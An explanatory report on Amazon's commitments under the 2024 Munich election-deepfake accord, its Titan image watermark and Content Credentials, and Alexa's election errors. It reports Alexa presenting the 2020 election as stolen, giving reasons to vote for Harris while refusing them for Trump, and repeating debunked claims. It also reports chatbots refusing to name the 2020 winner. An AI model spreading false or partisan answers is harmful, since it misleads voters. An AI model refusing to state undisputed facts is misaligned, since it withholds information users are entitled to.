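# Amazon and the 2024 Munich Tech Accord on Deceptive Election AI

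## What did Amazon promise in Munich?

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections (the accord) is a voluntary agreement in which technology companies pledged to counter AI-made fakes that could mislead voters. Amazon and 19 other companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political leaders and security officials in Germany. Amazon makes AI models, sells its own and other firms' models through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and runs video, shopping and voice services used by millions of people.

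Amazon appears in the launch release, AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), alongside model developers such as OpenAI and Google, social platforms such as Meta, TikTok and X, and the security firm McAfee. Six more companies and organisations had joined by 14 May 2024, when Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024) listed 26 signatories. Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* adds the advertising technology company Zefr, for a total of 27. Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, never joined.

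The signatories chose 2024 because more than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year. O'Brien and Swenson reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) that robocalls imitating President Biden's voice had already tried to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's January primary. Days before an election in Slovakia, fake recordings seemed to capture a liberal candidate discussing plans to raise beer prices and rig the vote. Such fakes cost little to make. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024) that colleagues had spent less than $20 on computing time to make convincing videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, though he speaks only a few words of either language. The US Congress had passed no law on AI in politics.

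When Amazon signed the accord, David Zapolsky, its general counsel and head of global public policy, said in the release that the company "is committed to upholding democracy" and that the accord "complements our existing efforts" to build reliable, secure and safe AI. He did not name any product or new measure. On the same day, Smith announced a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves and promised an annual transparency report. Amazon's commitments are set out only in the accord's common text.

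### Definition and scope

AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive AI election content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that either "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials or other key figures in an election, or give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

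This definition does not cover written text. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, objected to the omission because chatbots had already helped spread election misinformation. The definition also excludes "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools, although the signatories acknowledged that these can serve the same purposes. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is harder to classify. It answers in a synthetic voice, and a wrong answer about a polling date looks much like false information to voters. But the signatories were concerned about the "intentional and undisclosed" making and spreading of fakes, and a software error does not fit that description well.

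The scope clause narrows the promise further. It covers deceptive content that people create through a signatory's "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms or open foundational models" (general-purpose models that a developer releases for others to use and build on). It also covers deceptive content that people distribute on a signatory's "large-scale social or publishing platforms". In both cases, the company acts in line with its own policies. The clause excludes models and demos for research and for "primarily business-to-business" uses, on the grounds that they present different risks. Amazon sells its image models mainly to other businesses, so whether the accord covers them depends largely on how "primarily" is interpreted.

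### The eight commitments

The signatories undertook to do the following "through 2024":

1. Develop and use technology that reduces the risk, such as tools that identify realistic AI-made images or certify where content came from. This includes investing in provenance, meaning information about a piece of media's origin and later changes, and working toward machine-readable marks on the realistic output of models in scope.
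2. Assess the models in scope for the risk that people will use them to make deceptive AI election content.
3. Try to detect such content on their own distribution platforms, where it is meant for the public and could pass as real.
4. Try to respond appropriately to what they detect there, with regard for free expression and satire.
5. Share best practices with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals after incidents.
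6. Be open with the public about how they deal with such content, for instance by publishing their policies.
7. Keep talking to civil society organisations, academics and other experts around the world.
8. Support public awareness and resilience, for instance through education campaigns or open-source tools.

Commitment 2 concerns companies that make models, and commitments 3 and 4 concern companies that run platforms. Amazon does both. According to the launch release, each commitment applies where it is relevant to a company's services, so the company is the first to judge which ones apply to it.

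### Watermarks, Content Credentials and detectors

An invisible watermark is a signal in a picture's pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. Titan Image Generator, Amazon's image model during the 2024 elections, adds one to every picture by default, according to AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator model in Amazon Bedrock now generally available* (2024).

Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a file that record who or what made it, when, and with which tool. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A cryptographic hash and signature make changes to the record detectable, but anyone can still delete the record, which the Brennan Center called "trivially easy". Smith conceded this and recommended using an invisible watermark alongside the metadata.

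A detector is software that tests whether media came from AI. Some detectors look for one specific watermark, such as the tool described in AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*. Others, usually classifiers, estimate whether AI was used from features of the image or sound itself, and they can miss AI-made media or flag real media as AI-made.

### How far the wording binds

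Most of the commitments carry a qualifier. Under commitment 1, the companies are "working toward" the marks, and only "as appropriate". Under commitment 3, they are "seeking to detect" fakes by methods that "might include" those listed, so a company that looks and finds nothing has still met the commitment. Under commitment 4, they are "seeking to appropriately address" fakes, which could mean labeling them without removing them. O'Brien and Swenson pointed out on the day of the accord that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes.

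Commitments 2 and 6 use plainer verbs, "assessing" and "providing transparency", but they also have no deadline, and a company can assess a model without publishing the result. The accord sets no penalty for inaction and creates no body to judge compliance. WYSU's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) described the accord as largely an outline of work already under way, and Zapolsky's phrase about existing efforts fits that description.

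Critics immediately objected that the accord was voluntary. Nora Benavidez, a lawyer at the advocacy group Free Press, said in its *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) that such promises "simply aren't good enough", because companies commit to vague standards at every election and then don't fully deliver. She had some evidence for this, since Free Press had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023. Amazon is not in that count, so it is a reason to distrust the industry's promises in general but shows little about Amazon's.

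Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which signed the accord, told O'Brien and Swenson that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord did not try to impose "a straitjacket" on everybody. The reporters thought the vague commitments had probably helped to win over such a varied group of companies. Smith thought the obstacle at the end of 2023 had been more human than technical, because everyone agreed that something had to happen but too few companies were acting together. He added that the industry could not protect elections alone and should not try, since no one had elected its executives, and that new laws would have to come from governments.

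The Brussels think tank Bruegel defended the accord in *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024). It called the criticisms "valid, but also beside the point", because nobody yet had a complete solution and there was no time to put one into force before the year's elections. This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted binding global rules in 2024, but a weaker one to the Brennan Center's complaint that the companies had agreed on no way to report or measure their progress, which a voluntary accord could have included.

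In the US Senate, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Lindsey Graham backed the accord in a joint statement on signing day (Warner and Graham, 2024). Three months later Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to every signatory. In his letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, he called the commitments "high-level" but "a clear roadmap", and asked what Amazon was doing to carry them out (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024). His view has changed little since. In letters to AI companies before the 2026 midterm elections, he described the accord and similar voluntary efforts as imperfect, yet among "the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media (Warner, 2026).

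### Which parts of Amazon the promise could reach

Commitments 3 and 4 apply directly to Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, because it is a large social platform where anyone can broadcast to the public. Sellers upload pictures and customers post reviews on Amazon's online store, but it is debatable whether that makes the store a "publishing platform." Amazon does screen what appears there. In a 2024 reply to two senators about non-consensual intimate imagery, it wrote that it checks "images, videos, text, and audio in public-facing content" on its consumer services. Alexa is also large and open to the public, but it is unclear whether its output meets the definition of deceptive content.

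Amazon's Titan image models are the hardest to place within the accord's scope. Amazon sells Titan through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service where customers pay to use models from Amazon and other developers. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described the release as "aimed squarely at an enterprise audience", and ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* (2023) reported that Amazon was for the time being "focusing exclusively on enterprise customers". Based on these descriptions, Titan falls under the exclusion for models meant for business use. Commitment 2 and the part of commitment 1 about marking output would then not apply to it, since both cover only models in scope.

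Consumers were using Titan before Amazon signed the accord. Shaik (2024) reported in *Amazon Fire TV devices get AI Art in the US* that Amazon began a public preview in January 2024 of a feature that makes pictures on a television from a spoken request. McKay, in *You Can Now Create AI-Generated Art On Fire TV Devices*, identified the model behind it as Titan and noted that users could save the results to Amazon Photos for sharing. A tool for decorating a television screen is an unlikely source of election fakes, but it is free and publicly accessible, and customers had made over a million images with it by the time Fire TV turned ten later in 2024, according to Data Phoenix.

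Titan's use on Fire TV may bring it into scope, depending on whether the exclusion applies to models or to services. If it applies to models, Titan stays out of scope because businesses remained its main market. If it applies to services, Titan is in scope on Fire TV but not in Bedrock. The second reading seems better because the clause begins with content that people create through public platforms. Under the first, a company could also put a model sold mainly to businesses into any consumer product without the accord covering that use. Nobody has the authority to settle the point. Data Phoenix also described the Fire TV version as fine-tuned, meaning that Amazon had trained it further for this use, so one could treat it as a separate consumer model.

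PartyRock is a Bedrock playground for building small AI apps. AWS's *Introducing new PartyRock capabilities and free daily usage* (2024) says "anyone can use" it without an AWS account. Users had built over half a million apps there since November 2023. Its images first came from Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL rather than Titan, according to AWS Community's user guide, *AWS PartyRock*. PartyRock may still be in scope, because the clause covers content from a signatory's public platforms regardless of who built the model. According to AWS's *PartyRock introduces image playground, powered by Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), PartyRock added a public image playground for Amazon's newer image model, Nova Canvas, in April 2025. The accord's term had already ended by then.

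Some businesses buy access to Titan and build consumer products on it. Amazon's sale is then business-to-business, but the pictures may reach anyone. Warner asked Jassy whether licence terms require provenance marks when a third party builds a signatory's product into its own.

Amazon did not rely on the exclusion. According to the Brennan Center's (2025) evaluation of the signatories, Amazon cited Titan's watermark in its 2024 reply to Warner as evidence of its work under the accord. The evaluators also held Amazon to all eight commitments, but excused the chip designer Arm from four.

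## How does Amazon mark AI images, and what can the marks prove?

Titan Image Generator already had its default watermark when Amazon previewed the model in November 2023, three months before the Munich accord. Vasi Philomin, a vice president at AWS, said then that watermarking was among the voluntary commitments Amazon had made at the White House in July 2023. ETCentric, which reported his remarks, added that Amazon was preparing an interface where people could submit a picture to check its origin. In 2024, Amazon cited the watermark to Senator Warner as work under the accord, although it had already promised it elsewhere and built it before the accord existed.

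### From one watermark to a shared standard

Amazon designed the watermark itself. VentureBeat's *Amazon unveils Titan image generating AI* noted that other technology companies had embraced Content Credentials, and that a private system raised questions about whether different companies' tools would work together.

On 23 April 2024 Amazon released Titan for general use, along with a detector for its watermark. According to AWS (2024), customers could use the detector in the Bedrock console, the website where they manage the service. An interface called DetectGeneratedContent, which lets other software run the same check, was available only as a preview. Amazon named news organisations, content creators, risk analysts and fraud teams as likely users.

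Amazon adopted the shared standard in September 2024. C2PA (2024) announced on the 12th that Amazon had joined its steering committee, whose members included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On the 20th, 46 days before the US vote of 5 November, Amazon began adding Content Credentials by default to pictures from both versions of Titan, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). This appears to be the only new marking step Amazon took between the accord and the vote, since it had already announced the checking interface in 2023.

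Amazon's other steps came after the vote. It launched Nova Canvas and its video model, Nova Reel, on 3 December 2024 with watermarking among their safety controls (AWS News, *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). That month it also announced service cards, which set out a model's intended uses, limits and test results, for Titan Image Generator and the two Nova models (AWS, 2024). Amazon added Content Credentials to Nova Reel's videos on 17 June 2025 (AWS News, *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1*, 2025).

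### What the credentials record

The Content Credentials on a Titan picture include a signed record, called a manifest, that lists the model, the platform and the type of task, such as making a new image or editing an old one. A checker can use it to identify the tool that made the picture, but not which customer used the tool or why. The record also doesn't show whether the picture is trustworthy. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that C2PA does not intend its standard to determine this directly.

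Amazon's C2PA work also covers real footage. When Amazon joined, it was working to build Content Credentials into AWS Elemental MediaConvert, a service that prepares video for broadcast, so that news organisations could show where their material came from. According to an AWS post for media companies, its engineers also helped CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster, add manifests to its own videos. Marking real footage may be more useful in an election than marking AI images, because broadcasters have a reason to keep the credentials attached, while people who make fakes have a reason to remove them.

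### How a check works

Anyone with an AWS account that gives access to Bedrock can run the watermark detector. According to AWS's user guide *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, the user opens the watermark detection page in the console, uploads a JPG or PNG file of up to 18 megabytes and selects "Analyze". The page then reports whether it detected a watermark. Amazon offers the feature in only two AWS regions, both in the United States.

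The detector recognises only the watermark that Titan or Nova Canvas adds, not other companies' watermarks. It does not accept Nova Reel videos, but people can check the Content Credentials on those made since June 2025.

Antje Barth, who promotes AWS tools to developers, demonstrated the software interface in AWS's April 2024 launch post. She submitted a picture of an iguana made with Titan and got "GENERATED" with "HIGH" confidence. She then submitted a picture of a meerkat that she had made with Stable Diffusion XL, another company's model, and got "NOT_GENERATED". Barth correctly explained that Titan most likely had not made the second picture. But a journalist who saw only the label could easily take the AI-generated meerkat for a photograph. The console's wording is safer because it mentions only a watermark.

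A higher confidence score means the software found stronger evidence that the watermark is present. The score doesn't measure the probability that a picture is fake or whether it deceives anyone. Editing a picture can lower the score because the watermark exists only as a pattern in the pixels, and changing the pixels can damage part of that pattern, leaving the detector less to match.

Philomin said in 2023 that the watermark "cannot be cropped or compressed out". Amazon later described it more cautiously. The launch post called the watermarks "tamper-resistant" but warned that confidence may be low for a modified picture, and the user guide now warns of less accurate results in such cases. These statements do not strictly contradict Philomin, since cropping and compression are only two ways to change an image, but they make his claim a poor guide to how well the watermark survives changes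 in general.

### No published error rates

The user guide calls the detector "highly accurate" but gives no number. To judge the claim, readers would need to know the share of Titan pictures that the detector recognises, ideally before and after common edits, and the share of other pictures that it wrongly flags.

AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025), the model's service card, contains neither, though it includes many other measurements. For example, Titan blocked 90% of harmful prompts in one of Amazon's private test sets, and the share of harmless prompts it accepted in another test rose from 86.5% in version 1 to 91.6% in version 2. The card's only information about the watermark is that Titan adds it to all images and that customers can check for it.

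The card for the newer model, AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas*, follows the same pattern. Amazon reports that Nova Canvas blocked 98.8% of harmful prompts in a test with 3,000 samples, but describes the watermark and Content Credentials without giving a detection or error rate. Amazon can clearly measure its safety tools and publish the results, but the public has to rely on the company's claims about the watermark.

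### From Bedrock to a social feed

Amazon's safeguards on Titan may do more against election fakes than any watermark, because they can stop a picture from being made. Filters check the prompt before the model runs and the picture afterwards, and customers cannot turn them off. The safeguards also deter pictures of famous people, and the service card gives "the president at a KKK rally" as a prompt that Titan should refuse. But the card has no success rate for public figures, and a fake photograph of unknown election workers throwing away ballots would not show anyone famous. Titan is poorly suited to forging notices with a wrong polling date, because it usually garbles any text longer than a few words.

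If the picture gets through, it leaves Bedrock with both marks. Anyone who has the original file can open it in Verify, a website that reads Content Credentials, and see that it came from Titan.

If the maker posts a screenshot, or a copy with the metadata removed, the Content Credentials are gone and Verify has nothing to read. The watermark is in the pixels, so it probably survives, though the detector may report it with lower confidence if the maker has also edited the picture or the platform has compressed it.

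People who scroll past the post see no mark. A platform that reads Content Credentials could have labelled the original, but not this copy. Few services were ready to display the credentials anyway. Seven weeks before the US vote, Adobe (2024) still described Google's use of them in Search as a plan.

To find the watermark, someone has to suspect that the picture came from Amazon's model, save it, sign in to AWS and upload it. Because nothing in the picture points to Amazon, a fact-checker with no lead would have to try one company's detector after another, and would still miss fakes from models that leave no watermark. Amazon could not look the picture up in its own records either, because Bedrock does not store the images customers generate, according to the Titan card.

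A social platform could avoid the guesswork by automatically sending every uploaded picture to Amazon's interface, but that would mean building a large system on a preview that Amazon says may change. Alternatively, the companies could share their detectors, which they agreed in the accord to explore.

### What a result is worth

A Titan detector can catch only the fakes that came from Titan. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 fake election pictures are in circulation and 20 of them came from Titan. A perfect detector would find those 20 and miss the other 980, and Amazon could not catch more by improving the watermark.

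Now assume that 1,000 real photographs are circulating as well. Before any check, a picture chosen at random has a 50% chance of being fake. If a perfect detector finds no watermark in it, the picture is one of 1,980, of which 980 are fake, so its chance of being fake falls only slightly, to 49.5%.

False alarms matter too. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the 1,980 pictures that Titan did not make, it would raise about 20 false alarms along with its 20 correct detections, so about half of its findings would be wrong. At 0.1%, it would raise about two false alarms, and ten findings in eleven would be right. Amazon's detector may well be better than either, but without a published rate, nobody outside the company can tell. A candidate could also use a false alarm to dismiss a genuine photograph.

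The results mean more when a checker already has a reason to suspect Titan, such as a tip about who made the picture. Even then, "no watermark detected" means only that the picture probably did not come straight from Titan or Nova Canvas. It is not evidence that the picture is real, because an edited Titan picture or a fake from another company's model could give the same result.

A positive result is stronger evidence, but it indicates only that an Amazon model produced the image file. That file could be a harmless campaign illustration, or a real photograph whose background somebody replaced with Titan's editing tools. The watermark result identifies only the model, but Content Credentials, if still attached, also record the type of task, which can help to distinguish these cases.

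### The position in late 2026

Amazon has since withdrawn Nova Canvas and Nova Reel. Both reached end of life on 30 September 2026, and requests to them now fail, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. An earlier schedule, AWS's *Model lifecycle*, listed 30 June 2026 as the last day for version 2 of Titan Image Generator. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating its resources on a new flagship model. Nova 2 Omni, one of the models it had scaled back, had no announced end date. In December, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Amazon's newest model, Ergo, is for software engineering and for agents that carry out long tasks.

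In October 2026, two and a half years after the launch, Amazon's user guide still listed the detection interface as a preview. The guide also described the console version as a preview, although Amazon had announced it as generally available in April 2024. To use the interface, developers have to replace the latest version of Amazon's programming kit, which does not include it, with a special one. Pictures made with Titan and Nova Canvas still carry the watermark, so the detector remains useful for as long as Amazon keeps it running.

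The EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Nobody has to label content published before the duty applied.

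The duty therefore covers generators that Amazon itself provides in the EU today, but it came too late for Nova Canvas and Nova Reel. Because both were already on the market in August, Amazon had until 2 December to comply, and it withdrew them two months before that deadline. For future image models, the accord's loosely worded promise on marking matters much less in Europe, where a law with fines has replaced it.

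California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to a company that produces a generative AI system with more than one million monthly visitors or users and makes it publicly accessible in the state. Lawmakers delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Whether the law applies to Amazon depends on how many people use each system. Bedrock may not have a million business customers a month, while a generator inside a popular consumer product could easily exceed a million users. The number of images that customers made on Fire TV doesn't show whether the law applies, because the threshold is based on visitors or users.

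A company that meets the test must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system makes, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. National Law Review puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The company must also pass the duty on to businesses that license its system, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours if it learns the licensee is leaving out the required disclosures. Warner had asked Amazon's chief executive about this kind of licence term in 2024. The rules may change, since TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reported that lawmakers were already considering rewriting several of them.

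## Why did Alexa give false and uneven election answers?

In 2023, Alexa repeated false claims about the 2020 US election drawn from unvetted sources. In September 2024, it gave reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but refused to give any for Donald Trump, apparently because Amazon's staff had written a fixed refusal for questions about Trump but not for questions about Harris.

Before the 2018 midterms, Amazon invited customers to ask Alexa when the polls opened and what was on their ballot. It took ballot information from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit online encyclopedia, and results from the Associated Press. It also described a "war room" of writers, engineers and data scientists who would work to keep the answers accurate.

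### The "stolen" answers of 2023

When reporters asked Alexa about fraud in the 2020 election, it said the race was "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud", citing Rumble, a video site popular with conservatives, according to The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023). In another answer it called the 2020 races "notorious for many incidents of irregularities" and cited Substack, a newsletter service. It also falsely said that Trump had won Pennsylvania and credited "an Alexa answers contributor", meaning a customer who had supplied the answer.

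Alexa answered other phrasings correctly. It named Joe Biden, citing Reuters, when asked who won the 2020 election. When asked whether the results were fraudulent, it said there was no evidence of widespread fraud and cited CNN.

The way Alexa chose its answers helps explain the difference. Alexa turned the spoken question into text, and automated systems then looked for the most relevant information in sources that included Amazon's own data, licensed providers, websites such as Wikipedia, and answers from customers, which Amazon said it moderated. But the most relevant information could easily be false, because a page that alleges massive fraud closely matches a question about fraud. Alexa also read out only one answer, where a search engine would have shown several.

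Rival products did better on the same subject. Google Home cited Trump's attorney general, William Barr, as saying nobody had stolen the election. Apple's Siri offered links to articles disputing the claim, and ChatGPT rejected it, citing audits, recounts and court rulings. Google Home also speaks its answers aloud, so the spoken format alone does not explain Alexa's mistakes.

Amazon declined to explain why Alexa drew on unvetted sources. Its spokeswoman, Lauren Raemhild, described the responses as errors "delivered a small number of times", without giving a number, and said that Amazon had fixed them quickly once it learned of them. Meredith Broussard, who studies bias in technology at New York University, offered two informed guesses. Developers might have tried to balance sources from the left and right, although popular sources on each side vary greatly in quality, and Amazon might have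 neglected the old Alexa while it worked on a replacement.

### Why blocking questions left others wrong

After the reporters contacted Amazon, Alexa began answering the questions they had flagged with "I'm sorry, I'm not able to answer that", but it still answered others with claims of fraud. Blocking one question leaves the unreliable source in place, and the software can find it again when someone words the question differently, so staff have to anticipate each wording or wait for a complaint. Excluding sites such as Rumble from election answers would have covered many wordings at once, but Raemhild spoke only of "detecting and blocking inaccurate content".

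Later that month, two Democrats, Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Joseph Morelle, wrote to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. They asked for Amazon's policy on election misinformation on Alexa and its plans to make Alexa more accurate before the 2024 vote, according to The Hill's *Klobuchar, Morelle press Bezos on plans to prevent election misinformation on Alexa* (2023). They wanted prompt action because some ballots would go out as early as December.

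In June 2024, four months after Amazon signed the accord, Alexa still could not reliably name the winner of the 2020 election. It sometimes answered correctly, but several times it replied that Trump was the front-runner for the Republican nomination at 89.3%, according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft, Google and Amazon chatbots can't say who won the 2020 election* (2024). When reporters asked whether Trump had won in 2020, Alexa once gave his result against Ron DeSantis in Iowa in 2024.

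These answers were irrelevant rather than conspiratorial, which suggests some progress since October. But Alexa credited them to RealClearPolitics and Reuters, two of the sources Amazon had called credible in 2023. Using better sources had not made Alexa's answers match the questions. Amazon's spokeswoman, Kristy Schmidt, again said the company's policy was to block responses it found to be inaccurate.

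Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer, which both companies said was deliberate. Refusing kept them from spreading a false claim, but it also withheld a fact that nobody seriously disputes. ChatGPT and Siri answered correctly, so refusing was not the only way to avoid a false answer. Jacob Glick, a former investigative counsel to the House committee on the January 6 attack, wanted technology companies to give "clear information about undisputed facts".

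### Reasons for Harris, none for Trump

On 3 September 2024 a right-wing account on X posted a video in which a woman asked Alexa why she should vote for Trump. Alexa replied that it "cannot provide content that promotes a specific political party or a specific candidate". When the woman asked the same question about Harris, Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments" and praised her for breaking down gender barriers. Millions of people saw the video.

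Reporters got similar results on the Echo Dot and Echo Pop, two of Amazon's smart speakers, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers*. Alexa refused three times to give reasons to support Trump, in slightly different words each time. One answer about Harris mentioned her plan to address racial injustice, and another mentioned her "tough on crime approach".

On the Echo Show, which has a screen, Alexa's answers favoured neither candidate but made little sense. When asked about Trump, it said that the 2020 election would take place on 3 November 2020, and when asked about Harris, it gave a reply about who would win Alaska. AllSides (2024), which rates the political leanings of news outlets, confirmed the uneven answers but found that people could not always reproduce them. It also cited cases in which Alexa gave reasons to support Trump.

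### How the answer got through

Internal documents linked the problem to a component called Info LLM, according to The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024). The name apparently refers to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Amazon had added the component in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate, and at first recorded fewer errors on political questions.

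Amazon gave House Judiciary Committee staff a different part of the explanation, which a person familiar with the briefing described in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*. Amazon's information team writes manual overrides, which are fixed replies that Alexa gives to certain questions instead of generating an answer. The team had written overrides for requests for reasons to vote for Trump or Biden, but not for Harris, because few people were asking about her.

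Info LLM explains how Alexa produced a fluent case for a candidate, and the missing override explains why it did so only for Harris. If Amazon had written the override, Alexa would have refused both requests. Without Info LLM, its answer about Harris might have been as muddled as the replies on the Echo Show, though nobody has published a test of that.

In another case, a user asked why they should *not* vote for Trump, and Alexa offered "several reasons", including concerns about his stance on immigration. The override for Trump evidently covered requests for reasons to support him but not requests for reasons to oppose him. As in 2023, Amazon had protected particular questions without covering related ones.

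From 21 July, when Biden withdrew and Harris entered the race, to 2 September, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times. Writing replies to the most common requests first is sensible for ordinary questions, but it works badly for candidates because a refusal is neutral only if it applies to all of them. Amazon could have avoided the mistake by working from a list of candidates.

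Even if Alexa had praised Harris in response to all 225 requests, far more people would have learned of the answer from the videos than from their own speakers.

Amazon noticed the problem within an hour of the video's appearance and had an override for Harris in place within two hours, according to the same source. The company called this an error that it "quickly fixed". That is fair if measured from the video's appearance, but Harris had already been in the race for six weeks without an override. The figures and times come from Amazon through one unnamed person, and the documents are known only from press reports. Still, both accounts describe staff blocking the answers by hand soon after learning of them.

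### The charge of election interference

Steven Cheung, a Trump campaign spokesman, accused Amazon of "BIG TECH ELECTION INTERFERENCE!" The next day Graham (2024), the Republican senator who had backed the accord in February, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to demand an explanation. Graham argued that the different responses "suggest that Amazon technology is interfering in the election."

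Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, suggested that Amazon might be "selectively censoring information" about the election. He asked how Amazon had produced the Harris answer and whether it had corresponded with executive branch officials about Alexa's responses, according to Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship*. His committee had already subpoenaed Amazon in February 2023 over its moderation of political content, and he considered the new questions part of that inquiry.

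The evidence favours a mistake over deliberate bias. Amazon had written the same kind of refusal for Biden, which would be odd for a company trying to help the Democrats. AllSides found no evidence that Amazon intended the bias or that the Harris campaign had influenced Alexa. The inconsistent results across devices also look more like poor control than a plan. But the public has only a secondhand account of the briefing, which does not include an answer to Jordan's question about contacts with officials.

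Cheung made a better point when he asked whether Amazon would have caught the error "if nobody pointed it out on social media". According to the source, Amazon said it learned of the problem from the video. Even if Amazon did not interfere, it may have failed to check that Alexa treated the two main candidates alike.

At the briefing Amazon apologised and acknowledged that it "did not meet that bar" of political neutrality. It had since audited the system and written overrides for all candidates and some other election questions. VERIFY, a fact-checking team, tested several Echo devices on 6 September and found that the fix for Trump and Harris worked. Alexa refused to give reasons to vote for either candidate. When asked whom to vote for, it replied that voting is a choice for each eligible voter. Siri gave much the same reply, according to PhoneArena's *When it comes to the election, Siri,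 Alexa, and Gemini were outclassed*.

Overrides suit questions like these, which have no correct answer for a company to give, but they are less useful for facts that change. While looking into the Harris answer, an Amazon employee found that Alexa still named Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a candidate, although he had left the race in August. Info LLM had not caused that error. Amazon had to update the information to correct it, since a refusal would only have hidden it.

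### Wrong answers beyond elections

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found in October 2024 that Alexa was presenting claims as true that the charity had debunked. Alexa told users that a research facility in Alaska had generated the Northern Lights, that members of the UK Parliament could claim £50 for breakfast, and that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had announced a diplomatic boycott of Israel. It credited each answer to Full Fact.

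Full Fact's fact checks open with a box stating the claim, followed by a box with the verdict. The charity thought Alexa had probably read out the claim and left out the verdict. If so, Alexa was drawing false answers from a reliable source, and choosing better websites would not have helped. Google Assistant made the same mistake about the Northern Lights when the testers asked what Full Fact's website said, but answered the ordinary question correctly. Full Fact, which has received funding from Google, described its checks of other assistants as spot checks.

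Amazon fixed the reported answers, but Alexa gave other false answers to new questions. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) listed five more false claims that Alexa had credited to fact-checkers in Australia and the Philippines. One was that the US Food and Drug Administration had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists. Amazon acknowledged that its systems had taken the statements out of context, and said it was working on "any similar issues that might exist". By the next day Alexa had stopped giving those five answers. Five days after the test, it was still giving a false answer, taken from an entertainment site, about the marriage of the infectious disease expert Anthony Fauci.

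The fault behind the 2023 answers therefore affected more than election questions. Alexa could pick out a relevant sentence without determining whether its source endorsed it. Full Fact's tests do not show how often this happened, because the testers chose questions about known false claims and many of the answers were correct or refusals. The Harris answer had a different cause, but Amazon again relied on outsiders to find the problem and then fixed the answers they had found.

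### Does the accord cover Alexa's answers?

The "stolen" answers came four months before Amazon signed the accord, so they could not have broken it. They also would not have met its definition of deceptive election content, because a false claim about who won a past election does not fake a candidate or misinform anyone about how to vote. In addition, people wrote the original claims, and Alexa's software only selected them and read them out.

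AI generated the Harris answer during the accord's term, but Alexa did not imitate anyone, and praise for a candidate is not a voting instruction. The Echo Show's reply about 3 November 2020 comes closer to being one because it concerned an election date. But that date was nearly four years past, so the reply was unlikely to have sent anyone to the polls on the wrong day.

The accord might have covered a wrong date for the 2024 vote, but none of the reported answers gave one. Its commitment to assess models does not cover Alexa's mistakes either, because it concerns people who use a model to make fakes, not whether a company's own assistant answers voters correctly. Amazon nevertheless mentioned its Alexa policies when it reported to Senator Warner.

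### Alexa+ and the 2026 midterms

Amazon has since rebuilt the assistant around generative AI. It opened the new version, Alexa+, to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). That was nine months before the midterm elections.

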